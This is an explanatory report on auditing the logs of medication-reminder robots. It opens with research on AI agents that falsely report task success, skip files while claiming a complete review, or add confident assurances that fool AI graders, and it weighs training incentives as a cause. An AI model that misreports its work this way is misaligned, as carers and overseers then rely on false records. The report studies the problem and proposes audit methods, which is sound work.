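*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes VIGIL, a test that scores what the robot achieved separately from what it reported. Twenty models worked through 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. They saw only the robot's camera view, received no signal that an action had worked, and had to end each episode with a report.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 24.6% of its episodes with a false report, compared with 54.0% for GPT-5.4 and 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. These are shares of all episodes, so they aren't comparable with either of the RUIBench rates. Some models instead reached the goal without reporting it. InternVL3.5-38B did this in 201 of the 399 episodes where it reached the goal, continuing until it ran out of steps. A reminder robot that did this would leave taken doses out of the log.

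*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and software on 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, three times each. To end an attempt, the agent issued a command with a yes-or-no field for whether it had succeeded. A hidden program checked the outcome. The table shows how failed attempts ended for the three most successful combinations.

| Agent | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Made no claim |
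|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 20 | 3 (15.0%) | 14 (70.0%) | 3 (15.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own software | 38 | 13 (34.2%) | 14 (36.8%) | 11 (28.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 12 (29.3%) | 18 (43.9%) |

Attempts that ended without the agent claiming success or failure may make the agents look more honest than they are. In these three combinations, every such attempt hit a time or command limit before the agent gave a verdict. Among the failed attempts where Claude Opus 5 did make a claim, it claimed success in almost half, with either kind of software. Across all nine combinations, 345 of the 491 failed attempts ended without a claim. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false claim, but it made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts.

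GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, claimed success after 70.9% of its failures in RUIBench and 15.0% in CodeActionBench. The reporting format may be one reason. In CodeActionBench the agent always used the same command and filled in "yes" or "no". In RUIBench it had to either declare the task done or give up, and an agent that has placed three of four dominoes may not see that as giving up. But the tasks, cameras and limits also differed, so the comparison can't show that the reporting format caused the gap. It does show that a model's false-claim rate depends on the set-up, so a rate measured in one set-up can't be assumed to hold when the model runs in a new robot.

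### The same problem in software agents

False claims of success are easier to study in software agents, because a database or a list of commands records exactly what the agent did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs in which agents from eight model families handled simulated customer requests. In airline tasks, 45% of the failures ended with the agent telling the customer the job was done. The figure was 48% in retail but only 3% in telecoms.

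The simulated telecoms customers could check whether a fix had worked, which may have discouraged false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the data include only one such domain, with 15 false successes. In a second set of tasks, which used older models and involved personal apps for things like payments and music, 75.8% of the failures with an explicit verdict were reported as "success".

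Agents also claim to have done work that they never started. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing collections of files, such as the code of a billing service. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file. Agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, so about 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

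Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had at least opened every file. The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so their rates are probably higher than in routine work.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to everyday use. The researchers sampled 435 reports from real conversations between programmers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted, 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded. One agent changed some code and said this would ensure certain database tables existed, but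 the user restarted the server and got the same errors as before.

The measured rate of overclaiming also depends on who is judging. In *K-Bench* (2026), three AI judges assessed 1,602 attempts at scientific requests and marked overclaiming in 31.4% of their assessments. At least one judge marked it in 54.4% of the attempts, but all three marked it in only 12.9%. A claim that a dose was taken is simpler to judge than a scientific report because it depends only on whether the patient swallowed the tablet.

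### Misperception, habit or training

A robot might report success after a failed task because it misperceives the result, because it ends every task with the same report, or because its training rewarded claims of success. More than one of these explanations can apply, since training could produce the habit of always reporting success, and a robot with that habit could also misperceive results.

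Misperception clearly accounts for some errors. In part of VIGIL, the agent only had to look at an object and report its state, such as whether it was on or off. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.4% of these episodes right, GPT-5.4 got 72.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 got 45.6%. In RUIBench's T-shirt-folding task, a 2 cm misalignment covered only about eight pixels of the camera image.

But misperception can't be the whole explanation. The reviewers in Smyth and colleagues' experiment didn't have to rely on vision, because they already had a record of which files they had opened. In RUIBench, the fresh judge recognised most of the failures from images that the agent had already received, so the images contained enough evidence. The agent may still have overlooked it, since it was reporting after a long run, while the judge had only a few images and one question to answer. The fallen domino is stronger evidence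 against misperception, because Codex mentioned it in its own report, but it is a single case.

Two agent designs that Advani had to leave out of the analysis of personal apps are the clearest example of reporting success out of habit. They wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of what had happened, so their reports didn't show whether the task had worked. A reminder robot would have the same fault if the last step of its medication routine always wrote "completed".

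In VIGIL, between 65% and 88% of each model's false claims of success came when it had neither moved closer to the object nor changed anything relevant. This suggests a habit of claiming success, though Chen and colleagues point out that a model might instead have completely misjudged the situation, and their test can't tell the two apart.

In another test, the agents were told when an object was out of reach or something blocked the way. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, so it wasn't reporting success purely out of habit. But its rate of correctly completed and reported tasks rose by only 0.9 points, partly because more of its episodes now ended with no report. GPT-5.4's false reports fell by just 3.6 points, so a single explanation is unlikely to fit both models.

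Training incentives may lead a model to report success when it has failed. If the person or program grading its work during training reads only the final report, a false claim of success can score as well as a true one, and an honest admission of failure may score lower. Smyth and colleagues also suggest a more innocent explanation. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, training never gave it a reason to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it.

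Some evidence suggests that confident reports mislead graders. When Advani asked five language models to tell false successes from real ones, the best scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Advani looked more closely at three of the models and found that they rated runs with confident closing messages as more complete, whether or not the runs had succeeded. The judge in RUIBench did much better, perhaps because it saw images of the result and not the agent's claim. Yang and colleagues cite a system that was trained to simulate software environments and learned to add assurances of success to its output. Its scores from an AI judge went up, but its accuracy did not.

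Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful during training. The company then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. It reported that this reduced the problem. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of the file reviews they left incomplete. The remedy may have worked only on tasks like those in training, or other parts of training may have counteracted it.

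Neither Smyth and colleagues nor the robot experiments tested whether training causes overclaiming. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, grading one by checking the outcome and the other by reading only its report, and then compare the two copies' false claims.

The maker of a reminder robot could use a simpler test to tell misperception from the other explanations. The maker could show the robot's model a photograph of a pillbox with the morning tablet still inside and ask whether the patient has taken it, then show the same photograph at the end of a reminder conversation in which the patient has said yes. If the model answers correctly the first time but logs the dose as taken the second time, a better camera won't solve the problem.

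## Checking the robot's reports against outside evidence

A carer can catch many false reports of success by counting the tablets left in the box. But the count can mislead too, because a missing tablet may be on the floor. Each outside check detects one event between the pharmacy and the bloodstream, and people have to infer the rest.

| Check | What it shows | What it misses | Effort and privacy |
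|---|---|---|---|
| Pill count | How many tablets have left the box | When they left, and whether anyone swallowed them | A few minutes; someone looks through the patient's medicines |
| Refill records | Whether the pharmacy supplied enough medicine | Everything that happens at home | No work for the patient; the pharmacy shares records |
| Electronic cap or pillbox | When someone opened it | How many tablets came out, and who took them | Batteries, and moving the cap to each new bottle; a record of daily habits |
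| Weighing dock or dispenser | How many tablets came out, and when | What happened to them next | Returning the bottle to the dock; often an app and an online account |
| Inhaler sensor | Each attempt and, in some models, the technique | Doses from another inhaler | Attaching the sensor; some models record sound |
| Video or in-person observation | The patient putting the tablet in their mouth and swallowing | A tablet hidden in the cheek or spat out later | Staff time for every dose; the most intrusive check in daily life |
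| Ingestible sensor | That a marked pill reached the stomach | Doses taken while the patch is off | Special capsules and a patch on the skin; data from inside the body |
| Drug level in blood or urine | That the drug was in the body | The time of each dose | A sample and a test, often in a laboratory |

The studies below measured how well these checks work with pill bottles, dispensers and inhalers, but none tested the log of a talking or mobile reminder robot.

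### Patients' reports

Asking patients whether they took their medication is inexpensive and common. *Medication Adherence Measurement in Chronic Diseases* (2025) found that 225 of 314 adherence studies used questionnaires. But asking adds little if the robot's log already relies on the patient's acknowledgement.

Patients often report more doses than they take. In *Randomized pilot trial of cell phone support to improve medication adherence*, one group of adolescents and young adults reported 90% adherence halfway through treatment, while the electronic caps on their bottles recorded 52%. The cap data are weak evidence because only 22 of the 34 participants agreed to use a cap and only 10 returned it.

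Patients can also report fewer doses than they take. *Clinical feasibility of a quick response code-based digital self-reporting of medication adherence* followed 109 people on ticagrelor, a drug that helps prevent clots, who used a QR code to send an email after each dose. After a month, adherence was 88.9% according to the emails but 98.6% by pill count. Some people had evidently taken the tablet without sending the email.

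Patients' reports are even less useful when their memory is failing. Barnestein-Fonseca, Guerrero-Pertiñez and colleagues (2024), in *Is it possible to diagnose therapeutic adherence in mild cognitive impairment*, studied 387 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia who managed their own medicines. At the first visit, pill counts identified 67 of them as non-adherent. When asked four questions, such as whether they ever forget their medicine, only 39 of the 67 gave answers that identified them as non-adherent, perhaps because some did not remember missing doses.

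### Pill counts and refill records

Suppose a patient on apixaban starts the week with 14 tablets and ends it with three. Eleven are gone, so if the robot logged 13 doses as taken, at least two entries are wrong, unless she has another supply. A matching total is weaker evidence that the log is right, because she may have missed a dose on Tuesday and doubled one on Wednesday. A pillbox with a compartment for each dose is better because it shows which dose was not removed.

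Barnestein-Fonseca and colleagues used the pill count as their reference, but acknowledge that it confirms only that tablets were removed. A patient who knows a count is coming can also throw away the spare tablets.

According to *Adherence to Oral Chemotherapy in Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia during Maintenance Therapy*, refill records are less likely than pill counts or electronic monitors to change how patients behave, but they don't reflect dose changes or show whether anyone took the medicine. They may not even show whether the patient has it. The pharmacy data in *Group-Based Trajectory Model to Assess Adjuvant Endocrine Therapy Adherence Pattern* did not record whether patients had collected their prescriptions.

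Refill records can expose a large discrepancy in a robot's log, though they can't verify individual entries. If the robot reports 60 doses a month but the patient has collected only 60 tablets in three months, either the log is badly wrong or she has another source of tablets.

### Caps, scales and inhaler sensors

An electronic cap records the time of each opening. *The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence* (Zary, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) found that such devices vary widely in how well they distinguish people who take their doses from people who miss them. In the reviewed studies that compared electronic pillboxes with pill counts, the boxes correctly classified 25% to 99% of adherent patients (their sensitivity) and 69% to 100% of non-adherent patients (their specificity).

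The cut-off for adherence explains some of that range. In a Tanzanian study of 37 patients, 24 were adherent and 13 non-adherent by pill count. When the cut-off was 100% of doses recorded by the pillbox, its records correctly identified 6 of the 24 adherent patients and 9 of the 13 non-adherent ones. When the cut-off was 95%, they correctly identified 19 of the 24 and 2 of the 13. A manufacturer could therefore make its device look more accurate by choosing either cut-off and reporting only the better figure.

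Pillboxes can be much more accurate. In a Chinese study, researchers visited 319 patients unannounced and tested their urine for the colour that the drug rifampicin gives it. The box had recorded a dose in the previous 24 hours for 208 of the 209 patients who tested positive, and no dose for 105 of the 110 who tested negative.

Caps also record openings when no dose is taken and miss doses taken without opening the bottle. *Validation of the Sensal Health MyAide Smart Dock Medication Adherence Device* (Wallace, Ganna and Aparasu, 2025) cites a study of kidney transplant patients in which 62% of those with reliable cap data had cap records that differed from what they took. Some had opened the bottle to show the device to a visitor, opened the wrong bottle or taken tablets from another supply. Data can also go missing. Of the 12 adults in *A Mixed Methods Study of Medication Adherence in Adults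 with Neurofibromatosis*, five lost data because of flat batteries, one forgot to move the cap to the next bottle and one had a cap that never worked.

The MyAide Smart Dock avoids one weakness of caps by weighing the bottle before and after each removal to calculate how many tablets were taken out. Wallace and colleagues had three graduate students remove small mints 144 times, at seven-minute intervals, and log each removal in an online form. The dock's mint counts matched the students' logs every time, and its removal times matched in all but one case.

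This shows that the scale works when trained young adults follow written instructions in a quiet room, but not whether it works when someone with a tremor puts the bottle back crookedly or when tablets weigh much more or less than a mint. The study also reports perfect agreement on who removed the mints, but the students identified themselves by tapping in an app and wrote the reference log themselves. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the dock can't confirm that anyone swallowed what they removed.

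Inhalers show most clearly that a device's record of whether patients took their medication depends on the event it detects. In *Objective Assessment of Adherence and Inhaler Technique among Asthma and COPD Patients*, Hesso, Nabhani-Gebara and Kayyali (2023) fitted sound sensors to the inhalers of 18 patients in London who should have taken 1,080 doses between them in a month. The inhalers' own counters showed 1,072. The sensors recorded only 830 attempts within the month, because many patients were late and kept using the inhaler after the month ended. The technique was correct in only 396 of those attempts, so patients properly inhaled 37% of the doses due.

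*Digital remote maintenance inhaler adherence interventions in COPD* describes a similar comparison in 29 patients. Median adherence was 100% by refill records and by the dose counter, 79% by attempts at the right intervals, and 47% once the researchers excluded attempts with errors.

The sensors also make errors. An early version of the sound sensor detected inhalations with 89% accuracy, according to *Flowrate Sensing and Measurement in Portable Smart Inhalers*. Newer models may do better. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Optimization of Pulmonary Drug Delivery Performance* cites one whose airflow and volume measurements had correlations above 0.95 with those of an external instrument.

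### Watching the patient take the dose

Researchers often judge other checks against direct observation. *Technological Interventions for Medication Adherence in Adult Mental Health* describes two studies that observed participants by video call. Participants kept the pill container in view while they took out the medicine, then opened their mouths to show they hadn't hidden it in a cheek.

With recorded video, staff do not need to be available when the patient takes the dose. *A Cost Analysis of Implementing Asynchronous Video Directly Observed Therapy* examines a Ugandan programme in which patients filmed themselves swallowing each dose and uploaded the video. Mobile data cost about US$1 a week per patient, but trained staff still had to watch every video, and health workers followed up if no video arrived within 24 hours.

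Software could do some of the monitoring, but it may accept too many missed doses as taken. Zary and colleagues report on a program that assessed videos from 51 Ugandan patients. It recognised 95% of the doses that staff had seen patients take, but only 55% of those that staff judged not taken. *Artificial intelligence-based tools for patient support to enhance medication adherence* describes a system in which people check the videos that the software flags as suspicious. Reviewers who see only flagged videos can't correct the ones the software wrongly accepts.

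*A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors* (Basapur, Gellman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispenser for people with dementia that uses two cameras and checks that medication is taken. Thirty-five patients tried it in a clinic with their carers, and every pair completed at least one dispensing task, which is evidence that people can operate the device. But the patients only pretended to take the vitamin C it dispensed, so the study can't show whether the cameras distinguish swallowing from pretending.

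Watching a patient take a dose can also be dangerous if the patient has secretly been skipping the medicine. *How to Screen for Non-Adherence to Antihypertensive Therapy* describes clinics where a nurse watches patients take all their blood-pressure tablets over at least half a day. A quarter of the non-adherent patients developed symptoms of low blood pressure. A carer who suspects weeks of missed doses should therefore speak to the prescriber before insisting that the patient take all the tablets.

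Some people will refuse a camera. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, You and Zhou (2026) interviewed 11 older adults about a smart medication system. Several objected to continuous monitoring or automatic uploads, while others, including people with poor memory, welcomed automatic recording because it gave them less to do. For a patient who objects to cameras, a weekly count that she accepts will produce better evidence than a camera she covers up.

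### Sensors in the stomach and drugs in the blood

An ingestible sensor comes closest to recording the act of swallowing. *Technologies for Medication Adherence Monitoring and Technology Assessment Criteria* describes one that sits in a capsule with the medicine. Stomach fluid activates the sensor, a patch on the abdomen picks up its signal, and an app uploads the time. In experiments, the system detected 95% to 99.1% of doses.

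Ingestible sensors are less accurate in everyday use. *Ingestible electronic sensors to measure instantaneous medication adherence* reports accuracy of 68% to 90% in real clinical settings, and attributes the lower figures to people not using the system as intended. *Ingestible Sensors and Medication Adherence* describes a study of painkillers after fractures in which the system recorded 112 doses and the pill count showed 134. Either the sensor missed 22 doses or some of the tablets taken from the bottle were never swallowed, and we can't tell which from these two figures.

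A blood or urine test can show that a drug entered the body, but *Adherence to oral antineoplastic agents, an overview and meta-analysis* notes that people process drugs differently and that the test can't establish when they took each dose. Patients who are tested every few months can also take their tablets conscientiously for just a few days before each test.

Drug levels in the blood can give reason to doubt an electronic record that shows few missed doses. In *The use of combined remote electronic monitoring and blood concentrations of antipsychotics* (Šilhán, Hýža and colleagues, 2025), 55 outpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder used an electronic dispenser for a week and had their drug levels measured before and after. On average, they opened the dispenser correctly for 94.3% of doses. Of the 51 who did so at least 80% of the time, 13 had a drug level that changed by more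 than 30%.

The level rose in nine of those 13 patients, perhaps because they had been taking less medication before the study began. If so, the dispenser's record for the week could still be accurate. The drop in the other four is harder to explain if they swallowed what they removed, though metabolism, smoking and the exact time of the last dose also affect the level. Seventeen of the 55 patients were non-adherent by the combined test, but their doctors had judged 16 of those 17 to be adherent.

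### Comparing reports with verified outcomes

Once a household has chosen a check, it can compare the robot's entries with the verified outcomes. In an invented example, suppose 1,000 doses are due and a perfect check shows that the patient took 900. The robot reports "taken" for 97% of the doses she took and 60% of those she missed.

| | Verified taken | Verified missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
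| Robot reported "taken" | 873 | 60 | 933 |
| Robot made another entry | 27 | 40 | 67 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Only 60 of the 933 "taken" entries (6.4%) are false, but this means the robot fails to report 60 of the 100 missed doses. It records 913 doses correctly overall, just 13 more than a program that writes "taken" every time and never finds a missed dose.

The 6.4% also depends on how often the patient takes her medicine. Suppose she becomes depressed and takes only 600 of the next 1,000 doses, while the robot's two error rates stay the same. The robot now reports "taken" for 582 doses she took and 240 she missed, so 29% of its "taken" entries are false. Her daughter's trust in the log could be well calibrated in March and far too high in June. An audit should therefore report the robot's error rates for taken and missed doses separately.

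The robot's other 67 entries need checking too, because she took the tablet in 27 of those cases. A missing report can be even less informative. Zary and colleagues describe an Indian study of 597 tuberculosis patients who reported each dose by calling a phone number hidden under the tablets. Of the 201 who had not reported a recent dose, 157 had the drug in their urine.

### Checks that share an error

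A second check helps only if it can be right when the first one is wrong. Suppose a carer's check would catch 90% of missed doses, whatever the robot had logged. It would find 54 of the 60 missed doses that the robot failed to report. An app that reads the same lid switch as the robot would agree with the robot and miss all 60.

In the Indian study, health workers phoned patients who hadn't called in and asked whether they had taken the dose. Urine tests showed no recent dose in 72 of the 597 patients. Of those 72, 44 had not called in to report a dose, but after the health workers added what patients told them, only 28 were still recorded without one. The health workers' calls made the record worse at finding missed doses because they also relied on the patients' word. But they corrected many entries for people who had taken the drug, raising the share correctly recorded as having taken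 it from 70% to 85%.

There are many ways to mistakenly check a reminder robot's report against the same information the robot used. A nurse might ask the patient whether she took her tablet, an hour after the robot asked her the same question. A carer might count the tablets correctly but compare the total with the robot's outdated schedule instead of the current prescription.

A second check can help even when it uses the same camera. In RUIBench, a fresh judge caught most of the agents' false claims from images the agents had already received. But neither check can detect what happened out of the camera's view.

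Even separate devices can share an error. If a patient takes a tablet out of its container and leaves it on a saucer, the lid switch, the scale and the tablet count will all wrongly indicate that she took it. A person in the room could see the tablet, and a drug test might show that she had not been taking her tablets. The best second check is one that would still work when the first is most likely to be wrong.

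### What 120 clean checks can prove

Suppose carers check 120 reminders and find no failures. The robot might never fail, or it might fail occasionally and have been lucky. If it fails with probability *p* each time, and each reminder is an independent trial, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 120 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 0.025

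The clean record is therefore still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 2.5%, or about 36 failures a year at four reminders a day (1,460 a year). Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives nearly the same rate. If the carers had found one failure, the upper bound would be 3.9%, or about 57 failures a year.

The limits suggested earlier for the apixaban log were no more than 1 dose in 200 wrongly recorded as taken and 1 in 1,000 wrongly recorded as missed. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets them would take about 600 checks with no errors for the first limit and 3,000 for the second. At two doses a day, a household that checked every dose would need ten months for the first and more than four years for the second.

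The 120 checks give even weaker evidence about whether the robot detects missed doses. If the patient takes 90% of her medicine, only about 12 of the 120 will be misses. Even if the robot correctly reported all 12, the same formula, with 12 in place of 120, gives an upper bound of 22%, so the robot might still fail to report more than one missed dose in five. Studies in which nobody misses a dose can't measure this. Zary and colleagues could calculate only how often ingestible sensors detected doses that patients took, because staff had watched patients take every dose.

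### Repeated reminders to the same person

The formula treats 120 reminders as 120 independent trials, but the outcomes for one person are correlated. A man who can hear the robot from his armchair on Monday can probably hear it on Tuesday, and if his hearing aid breaks, he may miss every prompt for a week.

*Biosensing Technology to Track Adherence* describes ten people who took 110 pills containing ingestible sensors. The system recorded 96 of them, or 87%. Two people who had refused to use the system took all 14 unrecorded pills. A trial of only the other eight would have had a recording rate of 100%, however many pills they took.

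Statisticians allow for this by converting repeated checks into a smaller number of independent ones:

independent checks = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of checks, *m* is the number per person, and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 120 clean checks came from ten people with 12 each, and *ρ* is 0.3. The checks are then equivalent to about 28 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 2.5% to about 10%. If *ρ* is 1, they are equivalent to only ten, and the bound is 26%. The auditor can't estimate *ρ* from a record with no failures, so they have to take it from earlier data or assume a cautious value.

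Researchers often skip this step. Of the five studies in Zary and colleagues' review that analysed repeated observations of the same people, only one accounted for the repetition in its main analysis. The MyAide test has the same weakness. Its 144 correct counts would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 2.1% if they were independent, but they came from three students.

The overall failure rate cannot show which residents the robot fails, however it is adjusted. Suppose an auditor in a care home checks 100 spoken prompts. Residents with good hearing miss 2 of 80, and residents with hearing loss miss 6 of 20. The overall failure rate is 8%, but the rate is 2.5% for the first group and 30% for the second, which is the more relevant figure for a family whose father is hard of hearing.

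Results for medication devices vary just as sharply. *Performance-Based Usability of Medication Adherence Technologies Among Older Adults With Diverse Capabilities* (Baby, Elba and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of a dispenser in which people who scored at least 24 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test succeeded at 69% of tasks, compared with 34.7% for those who scored lower. In the paper's own study, 96 older adults tried up to seven of 13 reminder and dispensing devices without training. People with better cognition, vision and physical ability completed more tasks unaided, as did those with less busy daily lives. Many of the tasks, such as filling trays and setting alarms, required little hearing, but a robot that speaks from the hallway depends on the user's hearing at every dose.

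Performance also varies by setting. An electronic pillbox reviewed by Zary and colleagues recognised 96% of adherent patients in the United States but 54% in South Africa. A robot may also work in the kitchen and fail in the bedroom, as Tessa did for people in another part of the house. Auditors should at least separate results by hearing, cognition and home. Splitting the results leaves each group with fewer checks and a higher upper bound, so the groups most likely to have trouble need extra checks.

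### An audit procedure

One carer can do a basic check of a medication log with a compartment pillbox and a notebook, though a second person makes the check more convincing. The steps below use the apixaban patient as an example, whose 8 am dose can still be taken until 2 pm.

1. Write down what counts as a taken dose and which check will decide it. An empty compartment can settle most cases, but someone should also watch a few doses to find out whether she swallows what she removes.
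2. Choose doses at random from the current prescription. The robot's log is the wrong list to choose from because it may leave out doses that the robot never prompted. Include weekends, evenings and times when she is usually alone.
3. Ask her to agree to the checks in advance, but don't tell her which doses they will cover. People may take their medicine more carefully when they expect a check.
4. Look in the pillbox before looking at the log, and write down the time and the result. For the morning dose, 11 am is late enough to test whether the robot has raised an alert and early enough to act on a missed tablet.
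5. Compare the notes with the log as it stood at the time of the check, and enter each dose in a table like the one above, with an extra row for "not known" entries and an extra column for checks that gave no clear answer.
6. Calculate what share of missed doses the robot reported as taken, what share of taken doses it reported as missed, and what share of its "taken" entries were false. Give the number of checks and the upper bound with each.

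The fourth step is to check without first looking at the robot's log, because a carer who has already seen a green tick may assume that a loose tablet beside the box is an old one. Baby and colleagues similarly kept observers from influencing each other by having two researchers watch each session and record the results separately before agreeing on a final version.

Unclear and missing checks belong in the table because they may not be random. A carer is more likely to skip a check on a chaotic morning, when the patient is also more likely to miss her tablet. If 20 of 120 planned checks never happened and the other 100 found no failures, the honest result is "no failures in 100 checks, with 20 missing" rather than just "no failures".

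A manufacturer or care provider can pool these tables across homes, keeping each person's results grouped so that analysts can account for repeated checks on the same person. A single household can still find a large problem quickly. If the robot fails to report 60% of missed doses, it has about a 1% chance of correctly reporting five misses in a row.

The audit needs repeating whenever the software, the medication schedule or the patient's health changes, and the count of clean checks starts again from zero. A software update, for example, may replace the model that writes the log. Twenty clean checks after the change are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%, even if the checks are independent. Twenty checks are enough to catch an outdated schedule, which would show up at the first dose, but too few to show that an update hasn't made a rare error more common.

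## Judging a robot from trials and regulatory approval

A family can't audit a robot before buying it, so they have to rely on published trials, the manufacturer's figures and perhaps a regulatory mark. All of these can be accurate without showing how often the robot is right.

Whether people like a robot, whether it raises adherence and whether its records are accurate are separate questions. Interviews can answer the first. To show that the robot raised adherence, researchers need a comparison group without it and the same measurement in both groups. To show that its records are accurate, they need to check them dose by dose against outside evidence, which none of the robot trials below did.

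### A home robot for lung disease

The most informative trial of a reminder robot is probably the one in *Using Robots at Home to Support Patients With Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* (Broadbent, Garrett and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 60 people leaving a New Zealand hospital after treatment for this disease, which makes breathing progressively harder. They randomly assigned half to have iRobi, a robot with a touchscreen, at home for four months and the other half to receive usual care. iRobi reminded its users to take medicines, use their inhalers and exercise.

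The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the robot kept people out of hospital. The robot group spent 50 days in hospital with breathing problems and the comparison group spent 65, but chance could easily explain the difference. Each group had 15 admissions. This pilot trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The adherence result is more encouraging. Inhalers electronically recorded each use in both groups, so the measurements were comparable and didn't depend on what patients told the robot. The robot group took 48.5% of their prescribed puffs of long-acting medicine, against 29.5% in the comparison group. A gap that large would be unlikely if the robot had no effect (P = .03). But the robot group had more additional illnesses and more previous hospital stays. When the researchers adjusted for these differences, the result was no longer statistically significant (P = .07),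 and the data were compatible with adherence in the robot group being anywhere from 2 percentage points lower to 43 points higher.

The long-acting inhaler data also covered at most 26 people in the comparison group and 19 in the robot group. If the patients in the robot group without data were the ones who used their inhalers least, the real gap between the groups was smaller.

Physiotherapists also helped these patients, checking the data every working day and phoning those who were missing doses. They spent 49 hours on medical calls and other contact prompted by the monitoring, all of it with the robot group. A household that buys a similar robot without the physiotherapists can't assume it will get the same result.

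Half of the robots delivered had technical problems, including failed touchscreens, hard disks and network connections, and the physiotherapists spent another 62 hours on troubleshooting. One patient complained that the robot "would tell me to take medications I had already taken", but Broadbent and colleagues don't report how often that happened or how many prompts were missing, late or wrong.

Of the 25 patients interviewed afterwards, 19 liked the robot and said it helped remind them to take their medicine. Yet the robot group missed more than half of their long-acting doses on average. The six who disliked the robot tended to have better adherence at the start, so the researchers suggest offering robots only to people who struggle with their medicines.

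Broadbent's group had found no such benefit in an earlier trial, *Robots in older people's homes to improve medication adherence*. Twenty-nine residents of a retirement village spent six weeks with a robot and six weeks without one, in random order. Many called the robots useful, and the robots had relatively few faults, but they had no significant effect on adherence. The trial appears to be registered in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry as *Can robots improve quality of life for people living independently*. That entry lists a questionnaire as the measure of adherence and doesn't require participants to have trouble with their medicines. Reminders can't do much for people who already take nearly every tablet, and a questionnaire could miss a small improvement.

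### Dispensers and the problem of unequal measurement

A trial can have a comparison group and still not compare fairly. *Medication adherence support of an in-home electronic medication dispensing system* (Arain, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 50 people in Calgary to use an electronic dispenser or keep their usual pillboxes and packs. All were at least 50 years old and took five or more medicines. Over six months, average adherence was 98.35% with the dispenser and 91.17% without it.

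The 98.35% comes from the dispenser's own log, which counted a dose as taken if the patient removed the pouch within two hours, whether or not they swallowed the tablets. Patients in the comparison group marked each missed dose with an X on a paper calendar, and any missed dose they forgot to mark counted as taken. A dose taken five hours late counted as missed in the dispenser group but probably not in the comparison group. These errors push the result in different directions, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than seven points.

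The researchers also asked both groups the same questions. At six months, dispenser users said they missed doses less often than the other group, but the groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their adherence from 1 to 10. Only 31 people answered, and all of them knew whether they had the dispenser. Some dispensers had faults that interrupted the records, but Arain and colleagues don't report how many.

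The review *Effectiveness of eHealth for Medication Adherence in Renal Transplant Recipients* describes a trial of kidney transplant patients that had an even weaker comparison. The trial's dispensers recorded 97.8% adherence over 23,820 doses, but the researchers didn't monitor the comparison group, so the figure isn't evidence that the dispensers improved adherence.

A trial of a reminder device needs a comparison group because adherence can rise without the device. *Supporting the Medication Adherence of Older Mexican Adults Through External Cues* (Zárate-Bravo, García-Vázquez and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of a tablet computer that showed a parakeet and whistled when a medicine was due. All 16 participants had mild cognitive impairment, and half of them got the tablet. Research assistants counted everyone's pills each week. Adherence rose from 81% to 96% in the group with the tablet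 and from 80% to 88% in the comparison group. The comparison group's increase may have come from the weekly visits and a basket the researchers had supplied for organising medicines.

The difference between the groups during the trial was not statistically significant, and the researchers paid the parakeet group twice as much to take part. But adherence in that group fell to 77% after the tablet computers were taken away, which suggests the reminders had helped.

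This trial is also unusual in comparing a device's log with an outside check. Participants logged each dose by holding the medicine container against the tablet computer. Average adherence was about 97% by the log and 96% by pill count. The close match is reassuring, though individual entries can still be wrong. A higher figure also isn't always better, because some participants scored slightly above 100%, which can mean they took extra doses.

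### Voice assistants

Voice assistants are cheaper than robots and rely even more on users to report whether they took their medication. Corbett, Combs and colleagues (2021), in *Medication Adherence Reminder System for Virtual Home Assistants*, tested MedBuddy, a program for Amazon Echo speakers, for 60 days with 25 students who took contraceptive pills. The study had no comparison group. MedBuddy gave up to three reminders a day and stopped when the student said she had taken the pill.

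The students answered on only about half of the days, with individual rates from 7% to 87%. Some were separated from their speakers when the campus closed because of COVID-19. Only one student told MedBuddy that she had missed a pill. In all other answers, students said they had taken it, so the log contained almost no information about missed doses. Even so, 21 of the 23 students interviewed called MedBuddy effective, and students reported missing fewer pills than before.

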